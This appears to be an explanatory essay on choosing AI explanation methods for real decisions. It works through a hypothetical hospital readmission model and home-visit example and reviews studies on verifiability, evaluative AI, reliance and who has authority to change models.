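Recourse suits lending better than hospital care. The score decides whether an applicant gets a loan, so changing it gets him what he wants, whereas lowering a patient's risk score won't in itself keep her out of hospital.

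### Changing a prediction and changing an outcome

The ward could lower the patient's score to 29% by leaving seven medicines off her record, but that wouldn't improve her health. A neighbour who visits every morning might keep her out of hospital, but her score would stay at 45% because the record would still show that she lives alone.

The model estimates how often patients with these inputs come back. To decide about the visit, the nurse needs a different quantity:

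effect of a visit = risk if visited − risk if not visited

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a visit, and comparing patients who got visits with those who didn't can be badly misleading. Suppose the hospital's records look like this.

| Patients | Visited, then readmitted | Not visited, then readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Not frail | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
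| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Visited patients came back less often within each group but more often overall, because nurses mostly visited frail patients. If the hospital trained a model on these records without a measure of frailty, it would associate visits with higher risk. A faithful explanation would show a visit raising the risk score, and a recourse method could recommend cancelling the visit.

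An analyst can correct for this by comparing frail patients with frail patients, provided the records contain frailty and everything else that influenced both the nurses' choices and the patients' risk. A randomised trial is more reliable because chance decides who gets a visit, so the two groups should be similar even in ways that nobody recorded.

With a trial, the nurse could choose between her two patients. The first lives alone. Suppose the second has had three admissions, takes ten medicines and lives with her husband. Her log-odds are −3 + 1.8 + 1.0 = −0.2, so her readmission risk is also 45%. If the trial found that visits cut readmissions by 5 percentage points among people who live alone and by 1 point among everyone else, the first patient should get the visit, even if the second patient's risk were 60%.

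With a different trial result, the risk score could be a good guide to which patients the nurse should visit. If visits prevented one in five readmissions at every level of risk, they would lower the risk by 9 percentage points for a patient at 45% and by 2 points for a patient at 10%, so the nurse should visit the patients with the highest scores. The hospital can tell which of these situations it is in only from evidence about the effect of visits.

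Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a formal reason not to expect this evidence from an explanation. They define a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the value of each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone is worth ε, which is between 0 and 1. So the doctor should do the biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε.

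They then prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because it contains no new information about the patient. Real people overlook things and combine numbers badly, so an explanation may still help them use what is in the record. A trial of home visits would give even an ideal nurse new information.

Guo and colleagues divide the value of an explanation into three amounts that a team can estimate. The first is the most anyone could gain by using the case information perfectly instead of treating every case alike. The second is how much of that gain people currently miss. The third is how much the explanation improves their decisions. In a demonstration with chest X-rays and hospital records, the first amount was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without any case information. Similar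 past cases carried more information by themselves than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations fell far short of 0.12.

The first estimate takes little work, and a team can make it before choosing an explanation method. If perfect use of the inputs would hardly improve the decision, no way of explaining them will help much. But the invented hospital can't make this estimate for home visits from its usual records, because they don't show whose readmission a visit would have prevented.

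### Explanations that let people check the advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's advice. The paper's standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

In their main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has a path through it. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it quickly and solve only the mazes where the path hits a wall. This can improve her accuracy even if the AI is poor. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 10% of the time, and she can always tell when the AI is right. Together they are right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

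Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, including the first fraud experiment and the sepsis study. The remaining three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the 24 used feature attributions, which show what influenced a model but not whether its answer is right.

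The pattern is unusually clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, so the type of task could explain the difference. Fok and Weld would partly accept this, since they believe most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A stronger test would use one task and vary only whether people can check the answer.

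They also acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree and may work in only one direction. For example, a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. An attribution can sometimes expose an obvious error, such as a lung-cancer model relying on a mark outside the lung. More often, the model is wrong for a plausible reason, or it is right for a bad reason and the person may reject a correct answer.

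For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. People often find an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be a good way to check the answer. The tool that shows clinicians published studies provides this kind of justification. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as debugging.

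At discharge, the nurse can verify the model's inputs, such as whether the patient still lives alone, but no one can verify that the patient has a 45% risk of coming back.

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition also works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applicants who get the same prediction, one of whom later defaults. By the usual definition, the lender should have followed the advice for one and rejected it for the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time. Fok and Weld suggest asking instead whether people follow the AI when it is likely to do better than they would. This is fairer to the lender, but it requires knowing how well the lender and the AI each perform.

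People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people skip verification when the effort outweighs the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance, and people engaged with explanations more often when good performance earned a higher reward. A nurse with one minute per patient is likely to check only what takes a few seconds.

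Recent studies of language models mostly fit the argument. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on fact-checking explanations that linked relevant parts of the evidence to the AI's verdict or its certainty. These did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, perhaps because readers could see when a passage was out of context. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the explanations improved decisions.

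*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving on this measure requires outside information suited to the field. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' proof, although the proof assumes an ideal decision-maker and a language model's user is far from one.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

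Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to the recommended exit isn't much help, because the person can't tell whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would work better.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) makes a similar proposal, which he calls evaluative AI, for decisions in general. He compares two friends. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most explainable AI is like Bluster. It justifies a recommendation but offers little to a user who suspects that another option is better.

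His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the evidence in favour includes the lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against the diagnosis. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way, and then makes the final decision.

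Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with a justification doesn't encourage that search, because it leaves out most of the evidence against the recommendation.

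He recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are infrequent and important enough to justify the time. He also admits that it will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Evaluative AI doesn't help the decision-maker judge how much each outcome matters to the people it affects.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a formula called weight of evidence:

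weight = log [P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | any other hypothesis)]

For example, if 40% of lesions of one type bleed and 10% of all other lesions do, bleeding has a weight of ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.4 in favour of that type. A negative weight would count against it.

Each participant judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about the predicted price. The second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

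| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Evidence only | 59% | 54% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three prices | 76% | 53% | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the right answers. The group that saw evidence about every price scored significantly better than the others and took no longer. They were also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with right predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for the group that saw the prediction.

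The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. If people agreed with other models at these same rates, showing evidence about all three prices would reduce total reliance errors only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. With a more accurate model, the evidence would lead people to reject more right predictions than wrong ones. Evidence can also mislead. Le and colleagues report that for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and everyone chose medium, although the right answer was high.

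Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, obtained a less favourable result. They asked 290 people in the UK whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who got no help, a recommendation (alone or with an explanation), or evidence to explore without a recommendation. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the recommendation alone.

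Benk and Miller also looked at how much evidence people wanted before saying yes. They used two measures from signal detection theory, where H is the share of real themes that someone accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F), and criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A criterion above zero means that someone is reluctant to say a theme is real. The criterion was significantly lower than in the unaided group when people saw a recommendation, by 0.19 for the recommendation alone and 0.34 with an explanation. When people saw evidence but no recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which wasn't significant.

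Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, and it would be a serious one if "yes" meant accusing a suspect. But people in this experiment were very reluctant to say yes at baseline (the criterion was 1.16), and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "no". Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are equally susceptible, but the participants were lay people who differed in their knowledge of the task, so the study can't show how a radiologist would respond.

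The two experiments differ in their tasks and tools, so they don't settle whether evaluative AI leads to better decisions. Neither involved clinicians. Researchers have built clinical versions, such as the skin-cancer tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) is a long-running clinical case study of what such systems need. A good next test would be to show doctors past cases with known diagnoses and compare this approach with a plain recommendation.

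Such a tool would need evidence about visits as well as risk factors to help the discharge nurse compare visiting the first patient with visiting the second.

### Who may change what

Sometimes the right response to an explanation is to change the model. Garouani and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that classifies a person with a good credit history as high-risk because their credit score is high. An explanation can reveal this error without showing the developers how to fix it.

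A stakeholder may require that a language model never produce unsafe text, but an engineer can only change things like training data, parameters or filters. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this a translation gap in their July 2026 position paper. Most explanation methods don't specify which part of the system someone could change in response, who has permission to change it, or what else the change would affect. A developer may be free to retrain a model, while a doctor who wants to impose a safety rule may have no authority to change the model.

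The invented hospital could write these permissions down.

| What could change | Who may change it | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The entry "lives alone" | The nurse, after asking the patient | Nothing beyond this patient's score |
| The threshold for flagging | The ward's managers | Who is on the list |
| The weight of 0.8 for living alone | The engineers, after testing | The score of everyone who lives alone |
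| A rule against suggesting that patients stop medicines | The head pharmacist | The advice, but not the scores |

Suppose the nurse says this patient's score is too high, given that a neighbour looks in every day. The engineers could bring the patient's score just below 30% by cutting the weight for living alone from 0.8 to 0.15. But a patient with one admission, twelve medicines and no helpful neighbour would then drop from 40% to 26% and off the list. Adding an input for regular help at home would be better, if the hospital can collect it and the engineers can show that it improves the predictions.

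The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that this gap is common. 38% of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, although about three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful. People who find explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. The paper also gives the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found. The heat map is faithful, but it doesn't help her assess the risk or decide what to do next.

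They recommend systems that know each user's role and let people flag a problem or request a change. They also give researchers a checklist: a clear definition, claims that a test could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. It overlaps with the checklist by Orgad and colleagues but puts more weight on definitions. Both checklists come from position papers, and neither paper tests whether following its checklist leads to explanations that people act on.

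### What a selection framework would have to record

A framework meant to lead to action would need to record five things before anyone compares SHAP with LIME: the decision, the options, the threshold, authority and the evidence demanded. The decision theory used by Guo and colleagues covers the first two and part of the threshold. The inclusion of authority comes from the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, and the demand for evidence comes from the one by Orgad and colleagues.

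| Entry | What the team writes down | For the discharge nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decides what, and by when | She chooses which of two patients gets today's home visit |
| Options | Every action available, including doing nothing | Visit the first patient, visit the second, or keep the visit for tomorrow |
| Authority | Who may take each action, and who may change the record, the model or the threshold | She can book the visit and correct the record, but only a prescriber can stop a medicine |
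| Evidence | What shows that each action works, and for whom | A trial in which visits helped people who live alone more than others |
| Threshold | The result that would change the decision | A visit is worth making if it lowers the risk by at least 2.5 percentage points |

The threshold here applies to how much a visit lowers the risk of readmission, not to the risk score. If a visit costs $100 and a readmission costs $4,000, a visit pays for itself when it lowers the risk by at least 100 / 4,000, or 2.5 percentage points. In the invented trial, the first patient's expected benefit of 5 points meets this threshold, but the second patient's 1 point does not. The hospital may want a lower threshold, since a readmission also harms the patient.

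The team can derive the explanation requirements from these entries. The nurse needs to be able to confirm within a few seconds that the patient lives alone, and she needs to see the trial result for people who do. A line of text could meet both requirements. A SHAP chart would show "lives alone" among the inputs, but the team would have to add the trial result separately. If the evidence entry is blank, the hospital should find out whether visits work before it spends money on explaining the score.
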